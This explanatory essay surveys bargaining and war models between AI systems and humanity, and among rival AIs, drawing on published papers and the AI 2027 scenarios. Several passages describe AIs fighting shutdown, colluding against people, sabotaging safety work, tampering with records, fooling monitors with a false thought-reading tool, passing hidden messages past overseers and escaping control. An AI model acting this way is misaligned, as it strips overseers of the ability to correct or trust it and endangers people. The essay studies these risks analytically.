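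Salib and Goldstein think a right not to be shut down would be an unreliable remedy. The company could still make the AI work almost entirely for the company's benefit. The AI would accept this only if obeying gave it more than the 1,000 it could get by fighting, and people would honour the arrangement only if it left them more than the 3,000 they could get by leaving the AI alone. Meeting both conditions takes more than 4,000, so a deal is possible when a one-sided attack is worth 5,000 but not when it is worth 3,999. The AI would also know that people could repeal the right later.

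Salib and Goldstein would instead give AIs the legal right to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them, as companies can. A contract not to start a war would be useless, because the side that was attacked might not survive to sue. But a court could enforce a contract in which people supplied computing power and an AI supplied a cancer cure. Over time, billions of such exchanges could make peace worth more than winning a war. An AI that owned property would also have something to lose, so fines could deter it from fraud or violence.

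Suppose each year of trade adds 300 to the 3,000 that each side gets from peace. After seven years, peace has been worth 5,100, more than the 5,000 from a successful surprise attack. An AI that looked that far ahead would have no reason to attack people it trusted. It would still have a reason to attack people it expected to attack first, since fighting would give it 1,000 and doing nothing would give it 0. In this example, trade turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, so peace still depends on each side trusting the other.

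Fearon explains why repeated dealings might not create that trust. He imagines two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Normally, repeated dealings encourage cooperation because someone who is cheated can retaliate next time, but a dead gunslinger can't retaliate. Salib and Goldstein's proposal partly answers this by changing what each side wants, since a gunslinger who earns enough from the other's work would rather keep him alive.

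Salib and Goldstein argue that mutually beneficial rights also avoid the problem of shifting power. In the earlier two-round example, war was worth 0.12 more to humans than peace, so trade that brought them a little over 0.06 in each round would make peace the better choice. But a much stronger AI could renegotiate in the second round until humans again had only what they could expect from a war. Trade in the first round alone would then have to bring them more than 0.12. So trade can outweigh a moderate shift in power, but it doesn't make the AI's promises more credible.

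The historical evidence for peace through trade is mixed. Salib and Goldstein suggest that trade may explain why countries that depend on each other economically are less likely to go to war. But countries may trade more because they already trust each other, and Britain and Germany were major trading partners when they went to war in 1914. Trade also requires people to have something that AIs want. Salib and Goldstein expect human work to keep some value even after AIs become better at everything, because an AI's time might be too valuable to spend on less important tasks.

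Another worry is that the right to own property would help a hostile AI grow strong enough to attack. Salib and Goldstein reply that in cases where these rights made a difference, they would on average make people safer. This is plausible while AIs gain more from trade than they could from a takeover, but less plausible if their wealth brings them close to no longer needing people.

### When one side is far stronger

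Goldstein's argument doesn't cover AI systems that are dramatically stronger than people. He compares them to humans stepping on anthills, who have so little to lose in a fight that they don't bargain with the ants. Suppose an AI had a 99% chance of winning a war that would destroy 1% of the resources. Any deal acceptable to both sides would then give humans between about 1% and 2% of the total. If putting up with people and enforcing the deal used up more than another 1% of the total, the AI would prefer war.

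There would also be no war if AI were much weaker than people, since people could switch it off. The bargaining model applies when neither side is much stronger than the other. Salib and Goldstein expect AIs in this middle range to be the most common kind in the short and medium term. They add that even a superintelligent AI might belong there if it still gained from human work. But if AI improved very quickly, the period in which bargaining made sense might be short, and people who foresaw this would have a reason to attack before it ended.

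The model also treats humanity as one rational actor, but the leaders who start a war often don't suffer the consequences. Goldstein warns that politicians might blame AI for lost jobs and start a conflict to distract voters. A good deal for humanity as a whole would not necessarily prevent such a war.

### When an AI would attack if it were sure to win

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, January 2026) models an AI that would certainly succeed if it tried to take control. The AI receives a reward of 1 for every step in which it keeps running. While people are in control, they shut it down with probability *s* at each step. The AI can end this risk permanently by confronting them, at a one-off cost *C*. As in the theorems about power-seeking, γ measures the AI's patience.

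value of staying under human control = 1 / (1 − γ(1 − *s*))

value of confronting people = γ / (1 − γ) − *C*

If γ is 0.99 and *s*, the risk of shutdown at each step, is 1%, staying under control is worth about 50, and confrontation is worth 99 minus the reward lost in confronting people. The AI therefore confronts people whenever it would lose less than about 49 steps' worth of reward by doing so. If γ is 0.9 and *s* is 10%, that threshold falls to about 3.7. If γ is 0.5, the AI wouldn't confront people even if it lost nothing by doing so and *s* were 50%.

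The result depends heavily on how likely a shutdown is. If people cut the risk in the first case from 1% to 0.1%, the AI would accept a loss of only about 8 to escape it, and with no risk it would have no reason to confront them. This fits Salib and Goldstein's claim that the threat of shutdown encourages conflict. But Saklakov's AI cares only about its own reward and doesn't need anything that people own. A system that wanted their land or energy could have a reason to attack even if it faced no risk of shutdown.

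The assumption that the AI would certainly succeed is also a strong one. If failure left the AI with nothing, then in the first case an attempt would be worth making only if its chance of success were above 51%, even if it had no other downside. Saklakov also says, citing Turner and colleagues, that avoiding shutdown is the best policy for almost any goal, but what they prove in general is much weaker.

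Saklakov then adds people who can either trust the AI or shut it down first, and assumes that each side knows what the other stands to gain. If the AI would lose nothing by confronting people, no stable peace exists, because people would expect an attack and try to prevent it. If the AI would lose by confronting them, peace is possible, but people also have to know this. Saklakov notes that calculating a complex AI's incentives exactly may take an impractical amount of computation.

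However, the model allows no negotiation. In the first case, people might offer the AI a much lower risk of shutdown in return for peace, which would be better for both sides than a destructive fight. This would work only if the AI believed they would keep their promise, so the outcome would still depend on the commitment problem.

Saklakov's theorems cover one AI and a united humanity. For a world with several AIs, he only conjectures that if even one of them would lose nothing by seizing power, it could destabilise the whole system and draw the others into a conflict. He supports this with an analogy to arms races between states. The other AIs might have good reasons to stop the attacker, especially if its victory would leave them worse off than the existing peace. Whether they defended people, stayed out of the war or joined the attack would depend on what bargains the AIs could make with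 one another.

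## When AI systems with different values would fight each other

AI systems that want different things would have the same reason to settle their disputes without a war as AI and humanity would. They might also be much better than people at bargaining, which would make it harder to explain why they would ever fight.

Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022), in *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, give two possible explanations for why AGIs (artificial general intelligences), AIs that can do nearly any intellectual task a person can, might fight each other. By their own values, the AIs might lose nothing by fighting, because no available outcome would suit all of them better. Or a better outcome might exist, but AIs capable enough to start a war might not be capable enough to reach it. Clifton, in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, thinks it quite unlikely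 that an AI would lose nothing in a war, so most of the analysis concerns AIs that fight when they could all do better.

AI systems might go to war with each other even if each obeys the people it acts for. In Clifton's account, an early AI that was trying to do what people wanted could still lock in a disastrous bargaining position. It could also learn an aggressive bias from human behaviour, one that people wouldn't endorse on reflection.

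### Secrets that are dangerous to share

Suppose two AIs, A and B, dispute resources worth 100, and a war would destroy 20 of that. A thinks there is a 70% chance that B is weak, with a 10% chance of winning, and a 30% chance that B is strong, with a 60% chance of winning. A weak B would settle for 8, but a strong B would fight if offered less than 48.

A offers 8: (0.7 × 92) + (0.3 × 32) = 74

A offers 48: 52

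A does better on average with the low offer, even though it brings a 30% chance of war. If B is strong, the two AIs fight, although both would have preferred an equal split.

Like an AI in a dispute with people, B might be unable to prove its strength without revealing the secret behind it. A reputation for honesty can also be a weakness. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes an AI defending a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. The attacker will leave a strong castle alone, destroy a weak one, and raid the fields if it can't tell which it faces. An AI that cannot lie will announce a strong castle whenever it has one, so the attacker can infer from its silence that the castle is weak. If losing the castle is a loss of 100 and a raid is a loss of 10, the honest AI loses 50 on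 average, while an AI whose word nobody trusts loses only 10.

AIs might be able to avoid such a war in ways that people can't. Clifton suggests that each could make a copy of itself and let the copies inspect each other, then report back only what the originals need for a bargain. In the example, A would learn that B was strong but not why. B could also reveal its secrets only if A was bound not to exploit them and to accept a fair lottery in place of a war. AIs that could do both would always have an efficient agreement available, though they might still fail to settle on it. Miller and colleagues suggest something simpler, a program that reads every AI's code and publishes only what each one values.

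Inspection could fail for several reasons. An AI that took the time to build a more transparent successor might fall behind its rivals. Early AIs might learn to start wars before they learned to inspect one another. Even very advanced AIs might need to run enormous simulations of a complex rival to predict how hard it would fight, or might be unable to tell whether it had shown them its real secrets. Hammond and colleagues wrote in 2025 that this kind of mutual transparency had no practical applications yet.

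### Promises that nobody can enforce

Even AIs with no secrets from each other may be unable to keep a deal. Suppose two evenly matched AIs both want something they can't divide, which is worth 100 to whichever gets it but only 80 after a war. Drawing lots is worth 50 to each on average and a war is worth 40, so both would rather draw lots. But once they have drawn, the loser gets nothing by conceding and can still expect 40 from a war, so the lottery works only if something binds the loser to the result. Clifton gives a similar example of two countries that both claim a holy site.

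An AI might bind itself to a treaty by building a successor whose goal is to carry it out, or by changing its own values so that it would hate to break its word. But Miller and colleagues point out that an AI would gain more by only seeming to change. It could hide a program that later restored its old values, and the changed AI might not know about it. Other AIs would foresee this trick, so they would trust even a sincere change less.

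Very similar AIs may be able to cooperate without a guarantee. Hammond and colleagues explain that some decision theorists think an agent in a prisoner's dilemma with a near copy of itself should cooperate, because the copy will probably make the same choice. This reasoning might prevent conflict among copies of one company's model. It is much less reassuring for models with different training, which have less reason to expect each other to make the same choice.

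### Commitments made in haste

AI systems that can make binding promises can also make binding threats. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel will win, unless both drivers do this at about the same time, in which case they crash.

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argues that agents that choose actions purely for their expected consequences are both bullies and cowards. They will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and they give in to threats they believe. Whichever agent commits first can therefore control much of what the other does, so both have a reason to commit before they have thought carefully.

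Suppose two AIs must divide 100 and get nothing if they disagree. Each can commit in advance to taking at least 80. If only one does so, the other accepts 20, and if neither does, they split the sum equally. An AI that thinks its rival will commit with probability *r* can compare its options:

commit: 80(1 − *r*)

don't commit: 20*r* + 50(1 − *r*)

Committing is better whenever *r* is below 0.6. If each AI thinks there is a 50% chance that the other will commit, both will commit and get nothing. Neither has miscalculated, and inspecting each other after they commit would be too late.

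AIs that only wanted to be fair could end up in the same position. Kokotajlo imagines two that each decide to punish bullies severely but define bullying by different rules of fair division. Suppose each could gain at most 100. B can give A up to 50 without losing anything, but each further unit for A reduces B's gain by two. A rule proposed by the mathematician John Nash maximises the product of the two gains, which gives 50 to A and 100 to B. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives each side the same fraction of its maximum, which is about 67 each. If A followed the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule and B followed Nash's, each would see the offer that the other considered fair as bullying.

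In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo argues that even an intelligent AI may fail to see the disaster coming, because thinking longer means committing later, so it may bind itself while it is still less wise than it will become. Even if people seldom carry out ruinous threats, an AI could rewrite its code so that it would. Kokotajlo contrasts this with a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her sweets, but couldn't make herself go through with it. He is not certain that the problem is a big one, but he thinks the stakes justify much more work on it.

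*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) is more hopeful about artificial superintelligence (ASI). It originally argued that an AI could resist a rival's influence by not simulating the rival until it had made its own commitment. Its author soon found a potentially fatal flaw, and then claimed only that the proposed solution could stop a small overlap between demands from turning into a disaster.

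Clifton proposes that AIs agree in advance to try another round of bargaining before they fight if their commitments clash. A waiting period before any commitment became final might also help, although AIs could race to exploit it. Making commitments more credible without such safeguards could increase the danger by encouraging more threats. Hammond and colleagues cite the Soviet Union's "Dead Hand" system, which was designed to guarantee nuclear retaliation even if the country's leaders were incapacitated. The system was meant to deter an attack by being nearly impossible to stop, but this would also have made a mistake very hard to correct.

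### Values that favour harming a rival

An AI might want its rival to do badly. If two evenly matched AIs dispute 100 and a war would destroy 20, both would normally accept any split that gives each of them between 40 and 60. If each counts half of whatever the other gets as a loss to itself, that range narrows to between about 47 and 53. If each minds the other's gains as much as it values its own, an equal split is the only one that both consider as good as war, and neither would consider itself worse off if they fought instead.

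Clifton describes how training could produce a spiteful AI, even though few people would build one deliberately. If developers keep whichever agent scores best relative to its opponents, an agent gains by giving up 2 points to make its rival lose 5. Biologists have proposed similar explanations for spite in evolution. Extreme unforgivingness would have much the same effect as a reckless commitment, since an AI that would rather punish its rival forever than compromise would fight even if it hadn't committed to fighting beforehand.

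Pure spite may be rare, but milder spite matters because it makes every other cause of war worse. It leaves fewer divisions that both sides would accept, and when there are only a few, a small misjudgement of the other side's strength is enough to rule them all out.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues divide failures among groups of AIs into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. They use "miscoordination" only for AIs that share a goal and still get in each other's way, while Clifton uses it for clashing commitments.

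In one experiment, Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of the older model GPT-3.5 to pull over to the right for emergency vehicles, as in the United States, and another to pull over to the left, following Indian conventions. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Both models were meant to clear a path, and brief communication would have solved the problem. Hammond and colleagues expect such failures to become rarer as AIs get better at communicating and predicting one another.

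They are less optimistic about conflict, which arises when AIs' goals partly clash. More capable AIs might resolve disputes that people can't but then have harder disputes of their own, much as adults can stop children from fighting but still fight one another.

Collusion is cooperation that people don't want. After German petrol stations began to use pricing algorithms in 2017, margins rose by 28% in places where two stations competed, which suggests that the algorithms had learned to keep prices high together. In another study that Hammond and colleagues describe, GPT-4 managed in 26% of attempts to pass a hidden message to another model without an overseer noticing. Many plans for keeping AI safe rely on one AI reporting another's misbehaviour, so AIs that always cooperated with each other could be more dangerous for people than AIs with some rivalry between them.

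### What a war would mean for people

AIs at war would have reason to attack the power stations, data centres and networks that keep their rivals running. People depend on much of the same infrastructure, so large numbers could die even if no AI targeted them.

Automated systems have already suddenly harmed bystanders, though on a much smaller scale. In May 2010, the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. High-frequency trading programs probably didn't cause the crash, but they made it worse by exploiting temporary imbalances. Trading could be halted temporarily because people still controlled the exchanges, but they might have no similar way to stop a war between AIs.

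Whether AIs took such risks would depend partly on how much they cared about the bystanders. In the earlier example, A's low offer carried a 30% chance of war. If A valued the lives that a war would take at more than about 73, it would prefer the safe offer, and there would be no war. An AI indifferent to people would leave those deaths out of its calculation, as a factory owner might ignore pollution that drifts over someone else's town.

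Caring about people creates a different danger, however, because others can coerce an AI that cares about people by threatening to harm them. In a story by Miller and colleagues, an AI that has come to value human welfare realises that anyone who could credibly threaten to kill many people could force it to change its goals. It protects itself by acquiring an intense dislike of giving in to blackmail and making sure that potential blackmailers know this. This works if it deters everyone from making the threat, but if someone makes it anyway, the AI lets the hostages die.

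Such a policy also needs a definition of blackmail. Miller and colleagues ask how an AI should distinguish a rival that won't settle for less than 80 out of 100 from a barista who won't hand over a coffee until the customer pays. An AI that mistook an ordinary bargain for blackmail could refuse it and start a war in which people died.

Clifton describes a cleverer defence called a surrogate goal. Designers would make the AI respond to threats of some harmless act, such as simulating clouds, just as it would to threats against what its overseers actually value. A blackmailer could then win the same concessions by threatening to simulate clouds, and if bargaining failed, it would simulate clouds instead of killing people. The defence works only if the blackmailer believes the AI has this preference and if the blackmailer has no other reason to attack people.

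People could also lose out simply because sparing them uses resources. Suppose two rival AIs start with equal resources and can each double them every year, but one leaves people some land and energy, which cuts its yearly growth from 100% to 95%. After ten years it has 78% as much as its rival, and after fifty years 28%. Miller and colleagues argue that if falling slightly behind is usually fatal, competition could push AIs to give up almost everything they originally valued for whatever helps them survive. An AI that began with some affection for people might then keep very little of it. But in their story, the surviving AIs also adopt a little of one another's values to build trust, so nearly all of them end up caring slightly about people. This pressure would be weaker if sparing humanity took a much smaller share of resources, or if a small lead weren't decisive.

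Astral Codex Ten's *Tales of Takeover in CCF World*, a set of stories about a gradual rise of AI, compares people caught between rival AIs to Native Americans caught between European powers. At first, people could do enough damage to deter attacks, but this protection would weaken as AIs grew stronger. People might also draw the AIs into their own quarrels. Native leaders who were losing a civil war sometimes gave the British a foothold in return for military help, and their opponents then turned to the French. Both sides could see where this was leading, but whichever stopped first risked losing to the other.

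### The battle royale argument

The "AGI battle royale" is a well-known objection to the many stories of slow takeover in which one AI waits for years until it can beat humanity. According to this objection, waiting would be too dangerous for the AI because each year could bring more enemies. An AI that wanted to fill the universe with paperclips would be a mortal threat both to people and to an AI that wanted pencils. Even an update to its own software might produce a rival, if the new version preferred red paperclips and the old one blue.

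A simple model captures the dilemma. Suppose the AI's chance of defeating humanity is *P*, and *N* equally strong AIs would then fight over the prize:

chance of final victory = *P* / *N*

Suppose *P* starts at 1%, with only one AI in existence. If *P* doubles each year while *N* grows by half, the chance of final victory rises to about 5.6% after six years, so the AI should wait. If *N* doubles each year while *P* grows by half, the chance falls to about 0.2%, so the AI should attack immediately despite its 99% chance of failure. Slow-growing AIs, which have the least chance of winning, would therefore have the most reason to attack early.

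Rivalry could also help people more directly. An AI that was about to win would threaten all the others, so they might join people in stopping it. An AI might also expose a rival's plot to earn human trust.

The model assumes that only one goal can win and every other AI gets nothing. AIs that could divide the universe peacefully would have much less reason to hurry. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* argues from examples in nature that powerful agents with clashing goals usually settle into mutual benefit, avoidance or indifference. These examples are good evidence that a fight to the death isn't inevitable, but weaker evidence about how often such fights occur, because the species we can observe today are the ones that survived, and none of them could quickly redesign itself.

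The number of rivals might also be small. In a story that Astral Codex Ten credits to Kokotajlo, between three and ten companies train the most capable models, and all copies of a model share its basic values. A few such factions could keep track of one another far more easily than thousands of unrelated AIs. There would be many more factions if companies customised each copy heavily enough to change its deepest values.

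*AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) distinguishes futures with one ruling AI from those in which many AIs reach a fairly stable balance. *The Polarity Problem* offers a reason to prefer many. If each AI has a 10% chance of being aligned with people, a single ruler gives humanity a 10% chance, while a large population should include many AIs on humanity's side. With ten AIs, the chance of at least one ally is 65%, if each AI's alignment is independent of the others'. But companies that train their models in similar ways may make the same mistake in all of them. One ally among ten might also be too weak to protect anyone, and its concern for people would give the other nine a reason to take people hostage.

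### Failed attempts as warnings

If AIs had to attack before they were ready, people would probably see many failed takeover attempts. Astral Codex Ten likewise predicts more warnings if AI advances gradually, and suggests that people could recover from their first few mistakes in aligning it. But its scenarios leave only three or four years for the decisive struggle, so people would have to act quickly or have a plan ready.

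An AI could stage a limited attack, or provoke a weaker AI into one, to frighten governments into restricting the development of new systems that might become its rivals. People would be right to take the attack seriously, but the restrictions would protect the AI that arranged it.

AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) describes a scenario with a smaller warning. A hospital network asks an AI to update the software that dispenses medication. To make the software faster, the AI removes a rarely triggered safety check, and four intensive-care patients die of overdoses. The AI's developer, NeuroMorph, discovers that the AI knew about the danger and didn't mention it. Protests follow, and the company withdraws the model. Congress requires AI companies to submit their most advanced models for security testing and approves $1.5 billion for safety research.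 NeuroMorph raises the share of its computing power spent on safety from 4% to 9%. But the race between companies continues, and a few months later a more capable AI from a rival company escapes.

The scenario illustrates how a real response could still be inadequate, but it is not evidence that one would be. Its author says in a comment on the AI Futures Project blog that job losses and wider familiarity with powerful models would also help alert the public, but finds it plausible that people "won't care until it's too late".

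How much people learn from each failure could matter more than how many failures there are. Suppose every attempt at takeover has a 1% chance of success. After a hundred attempts, the chance that at least one has succeeded is 63%. If people respond to each failure well enough to halve the next attempt's chance, the overall chance never rises above about 2%, however many attempts follow. Failed attempts could also kill many people. Killing a million people is much easier than defeating eight billion, so an AI with almost no hope of taking over the world could still cause one of the worst disasters in history.

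## When AI systems with different values would make a deal against humans

AIs that are good at settling their disputes could settle them at human expense, though rival AIs might also protect people by exposing and restraining one another. Suppose two AIs and humanity each control a third of the world's resources, and any two of them could defeat the third at little cost. If the AIs join forces and split everything equally, each gets half instead of a third. As long as both gain from the deal and trust each other to keep it, they don't need to like each other or have similar goals.

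People could form the same kind of alliance with one of the AIs, so the arithmetic alone doesn't mean that people would lose. They are likely to lose, though, if the AIs can make binding agreements with each other but not with people. Two detailed scenarios, from 2025 and 2026, describe how this could happen.

### The race ending of *AI 2027*

Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors published *AI 2027* in April 2025 as their best guess about the future, after about 25 tabletop exercises and feedback from more than 100 people. They thought 2027 was the most likely single year for AI to match people across the board, though their median dates ranged from 2028 to 2035. The scenario has two endings, and AI systems make a deal against humanity in the one where the United States and China keep racing.

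In this ending, a fictional American company called OpenBrain relies on an AI, Agent-4, for its research. Agent-4's goals are to keep doing research and gain influence, with almost no concern for people. OpenBrain's researchers find signs that it is sabotaging their safety work. But the leading Chinese company, DeepCent, is only two months behind, and the committee that oversees OpenBrain votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, whose one goal is to make the world safe for Agent-4.

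By the middle of 2028, Agent-5 is far more intelligent than any person and is a trusted adviser to much of the US government. China's AI, DeepCent-2, recognises that Agent-5 is doing what DeepCent-2 would do given the chance. Their goals differ somewhat, but they agree to support each other's interests against humans. Each then convinces its own country's military that the other country is building terrifying weapons. Both governments respond by giving their AIs more control over the armed forces and by creating special economic zones, which produce a million robots a month by the end of the year.

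In 2029 the AIs propose peace. Both countries will replace their AIs with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1. The public believes it will want America and China to flourish, but it serves a compromise between the two AIs' goals. For a while people enjoy cures for most diseases and a luxurious basic income. In mid-2030 Consensus-1 decides that people are in the way of its factories and kills almost everyone with biological weapons and drones. It covers the Earth with data centres and laboratories, where humanlike creatures sit in offices and approve of everything, because this satisfies some of Agent-4's drives.

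In this story, each AI uses the rivalry between America and China to argue for more power. The two AIs are secretly cooperating, so the rivalry does nothing to restrain them, and every weapon that either country builds against the other strengthens both AIs.

The killing depends on both AIs caring almost nothing about people. In its notes, *AI 2027* says it is also quite plausible that Agent-4 would care about people to some extent. A successor that had to satisfy both AIs might then spare humanity, especially if doing so took few resources. If each AI had an independent 20% chance of insisting on this, there would be a 36% chance that at least one would. The chance would be closer to 20% if similar training had given them similar values.

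### How a joint successor makes a deal binding

AIs that don't trust each other face a commitment problem. *AI 2027* proposes a solution that works roughly as follows:

1. The AIs agree on terms, such as how to divide the world's resources.
2. They jointly design a new AI whose goal is to carry out those terms.
3. Each side gradually replaces its old AI with the new one, while the other side checks that it is really doing so.
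4. Once the new AI runs most of the machines on both sides, it enforces the deal and searches for hidden data centres that still run the old AIs.

Suppose each side has 100 equally useful machines and has replaced a fraction *f* of them. A side that breaks the deal has to fight the other side's machines as well as those of its own that already run the new AI:

machines for the side that breaks the deal = 100 × (1 − *f*)

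machines against it = 100 + (100 × *f*)

Before the replacement starts, the two sides are evenly matched. At 30% completion, a side that breaks the deal has 70 machines against 130, and at 80%, it has 20 against 180. By then, hiding a few data centres would make little difference.

The early stages are riskier if one side is stronger. In the scenario, OpenBrain has 20% of the world's AI computing power in August 2027 and DeepCent has 10%. If both replaced their machines at the same pace, OpenBrain's AI would have more machines than its opponents until a quarter had been replaced. The AIs would therefore need another reason to keep the deal at first, such as the damage a war would do to both.

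The second step is the hardest. A developer that could reliably give an AI the goal of following a company's rules could also give it the goal of following a treaty, but nobody can reliably do this for a superintelligence today. Agent-4 starts out understanding AI goals little better than its makers do. It succeeds because 300,000 copies of it work on the problem at about 60 times human speed. It can also try designs that contain copies of itself, which people can't easily do with human minds. If alignment turned out to be nearly as hard for AIs as for people, neither AI could be sure what the successor would do, so replacing themselves with it would be risky.

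### Why people could not check the successor

International monitors in *AI 2027* can confirm that America has swapped its old chips for new ones that run Consensus-1, but this doesn't reveal Consensus-1's goals. Both AIs know its goals because they designed it, while people have to rely on tests and on what the AIs say.

By this stage in the scenario, people have lost their means of testing advanced AIs. OpenBrain's monitoring relies mostly on Agent-2, an obsolete model, because the company finds it hard to justify paying more to run an AI less intelligent than Agent-5. Agent-4 also helps with the monitoring, but it is colluding with Agent-5, its successor. According to Kokotajlo and Lifland, staff can still read all of Agent-5's code but cannot understand it. Agent-5 builds them a tool that supposedly reads an AI's thoughts. The tool gives accurate results in every test case, then falsely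 reports that Agent-5's own thoughts are harmless.

Agent-4's earlier scheming was hard to spot for a different reason. Research on making Agent-5 loyal to Agent-4 looks very much like research on making it loyal to OpenBrain, so Agent-4 could do most of the work openly.

All this happens because OpenBrain let an AI it already suspected design its own successor. Inspectors with independent tools and an older AI they had good reason to trust would be in a stronger position, though they might still fail to understand a system far more intelligent than they are.

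### A deal that leaves people a quarter of space

The AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario changes two assumptions: OpenBrain has two strong American competitors, and Agent-4 resists being shut down. The scenario also includes a powerful AI that sides with humanity, or at least with America.

When Agent-4 expects OpenBrain to discover its disloyalty, it secretly helps Chinese hackers steal a copy of it. DeepCent gives the copy to its own misaligned AI, Deep-1, to study. Each AI would like to cooperate now and betray the other later. They prevent betrayal by merging their operations, so that hundreds of thousands of copies of both work throughout DeepCent and neither could seize power alone. Deep-1 learns enough from Agent-4 to become a much stronger system, Deep-2.

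The US government uses Agent-4 and Elara-3, an AI from the rival company Elaris Labs, to test each other's alignment. Elara-3 correctly concludes that Agent-4 is hostile. But Agent-4 has tampered with its own records and casts doubt on Elara-3, so the results look ambiguous to human experts. The president orders Agent-4 shut down anyway and transfers most of OpenBrain's computing power to Elaris.

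Agent-4, which has already escaped from DeepCent, publishes itself online and offers its services to dozens of governments. It tells them that America shut it down for refusing to serve American dominance. The United States responds by offering other countries a share of 15% of its AI computing power if they let inspectors check their data centres for Agent-4. More than a dozen countries, including Russia, India and Brazil, refuse and start using Agent-4. As tensions rise, many of them let it choose targets for their drones and missiles. It also secretly gains access to other countries' military software and helps terrorist groups develop biological weapons.

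Agent-4 and Deep-2 still put their chance of taking over at only 10%, and much of that depends on turning people against each other. Iran attacks an Elaris data centre, and Russia and China threaten nuclear war if America keeps developing AI. When America retaliates against Iran but goes no further, the two AIs contact Elara-3 and offer to divide up the universe, with 50% of space going to Deep-2, 25% to Agent-4, and 25% to Elara-3 to manage for America and its allies. The two misaligned AIs care little about Earth, so Elara-3 can do what it likes there.

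It may seem odd that AIs with a 10% chance of victory could obtain 75% of space. The AI Futures Project explains that Elara-3 is averse to both killing and risk, while the other two AIs are more willing to gamble because they expect to become irrelevant if they wait. The terms also depend on how much each side values Earth. If Earth made up 80% of what Elara-3 valued and space made up the rest, the deal would be worth:

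0.8 + (0.2 × 0.25) = 0.85

A 90% chance of winning everything would be worth 0.9, before subtracting war damage. Elara-3 should therefore accept the deal if a war would destroy more than about 6% of what it values. If space made up 80% of the total instead, the deal would be worth only 0.4, and Elara-3 should accept it only if a war would destroy more than about 56%. Such a deal is much harder to reach if the misaligned AIs also want Earth's land and energy, as Consensus-1 does in *AI 2027*.

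Enforcing the deal requires another Consensus-1, which is quick to design, and enough chips that can run only that AI, which take nearly a year to make. Meanwhile, governments shut down about 90% of the world's AI computing power, cut the cables that would let the remaining chips train new models, and monitor laboratories closely. By the end of 2028, Consensus-1 runs on most of the world's AI chips. America's leaders know about the division of space, but most of the world thinks the treaty is only about arms control. Decades later, Elara-3 helps to overthrow China's government, whose AI had betrayed it.

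The AI Futures Project says the deal could just as plausibly have collapsed. Agent-4 and Deep-2 would then have tried to take over, and a world war would have followed. The scenario's author can't tell which outcome is more likely, and chose the peaceful one largely because it was easier to model. Kokotajlo comments that events happen a little too fast and go a little too well, though similar things often happen in the group's tabletop exercises. These exercises help show which strategies people find plausible, but the players are only imagining what a superhuman AI would do.

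### What separates the two outcomes

| | Race ending of *AI 2027* | 2026 scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Is any leading AI on people's side? | No | Elara-3, with the US government's support |
| What stops the misaligned AIs from betraying each other? | A joint successor | Mutual dependence, then a joint successor |
| Who knows the real terms? | Only the AIs | The AIs and America's leaders |
| How do the parties enforce the deal before the successor is ready? | Each side monitors the other's replacement | Shutdowns, inspections and mass surveillance |
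| What happens to people? | Almost all of them die | They survive but lose three-quarters of space |

Mutual dependence and enforcement help the AIs keep their agreements in both stories. Whether the agreement protects people depends instead on the presence of Elara-3, because it has enough computing power behind it that the other AIs would probably lose a war, and it reports their offer to the White House.

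But the scenario assumes that Elara-3 exists. Competition between more companies makes it more likely that at least one will succeed at alignment, but it also gives each a reason to hurry. The scenario's author admits to being more optimistic about alignment than the rest of the team.

According to the AI Futures Project, an aligned AI has two advantages over a misaligned one. It can prove its alignment more easily, because it is telling the truth and false stories tend to contain inconsistencies. People who recognise that it is aligned will support it. In the scenario, this support gives Elara-3 the computing power to overtake AIs that were ahead of it. An honest AI can also help keep its successors honest, because it reports when its values start to drift, so its developers can correct the next version.

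A misaligned AI has an advantage over an aligned one because it is willing to do harm. If attacking is easier than defending in an important field, such as computer security, a misaligned AI can exploit this, while an aligned AI usually won't. A misaligned AI can also act without permission. For example, the misaligned Agent-4 helps criminal gangs so that governments will turn to it for policing, but the aligned Elara-3 would either reject such a plan or ask its overseers first.

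A slow contest seems to favour the aligned AI, provided that people have identified it correctly and given it the resources it needs. The truth becomes more useful to it as people gather evidence, and people need time to turn their support into factories and data centres, while a misaligned AI can exploit a weakness immediately.

### Whether defences would keep up

In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, accepts most of the scenario for the sake of argument but rejects its ending. He says the scenario gives the leading AI almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they were. Yet in the same scenario, medicine cures cancer and ageing by 2029. If the strongest AI can cover fields and forests with factories by 2030, he argues, the second-strongest should be able to install air filters and sensors in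 people's buildings.

He gives an example of how ordinary defences could combine against a pandemic. Cleaner air might cut transmission to a quarter, immediate warnings to infected people might cut it to a third, and stronger immunity might reduce it by another factor of 1.5:

4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18

Buterin says an eighteenfold reduction would be enough to stop any airborne disease that exists today. The multiplication assumes that most people adopt all three defences and that each works as well alongside the others as alone. The result is also less relevant to a weapon that an AI had designed to get past these defences.

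Buterin doesn't think these defences would guarantee victory. They might only need to make an attack likely to partly fail, because an AI that already has a powerful position has a lot to lose.

He names three conditions for the defences to work. The AI must not control all local security forces, it must not be able to hack everyone's defences at once, and it must not control information so completely that nobody wants to defend themselves. For the second, he expects software developers to use AI to find security flaws before attackers do. For the third, he suggests giving people their own loyal AIs to warn them about manipulation, starting with politicians and other decision-makers.

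Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, replies that in the race ending nobody learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone. People would rely on a misaligned AI, or on products derived from it, to build their defences. It could work on many impressive projects but leave out or sabotage the few that might stop a takeover. Abram Demski argues similarly in the comments that if all the best AIs belong to one coalition, the second-strongest AI won't install the sensors either.

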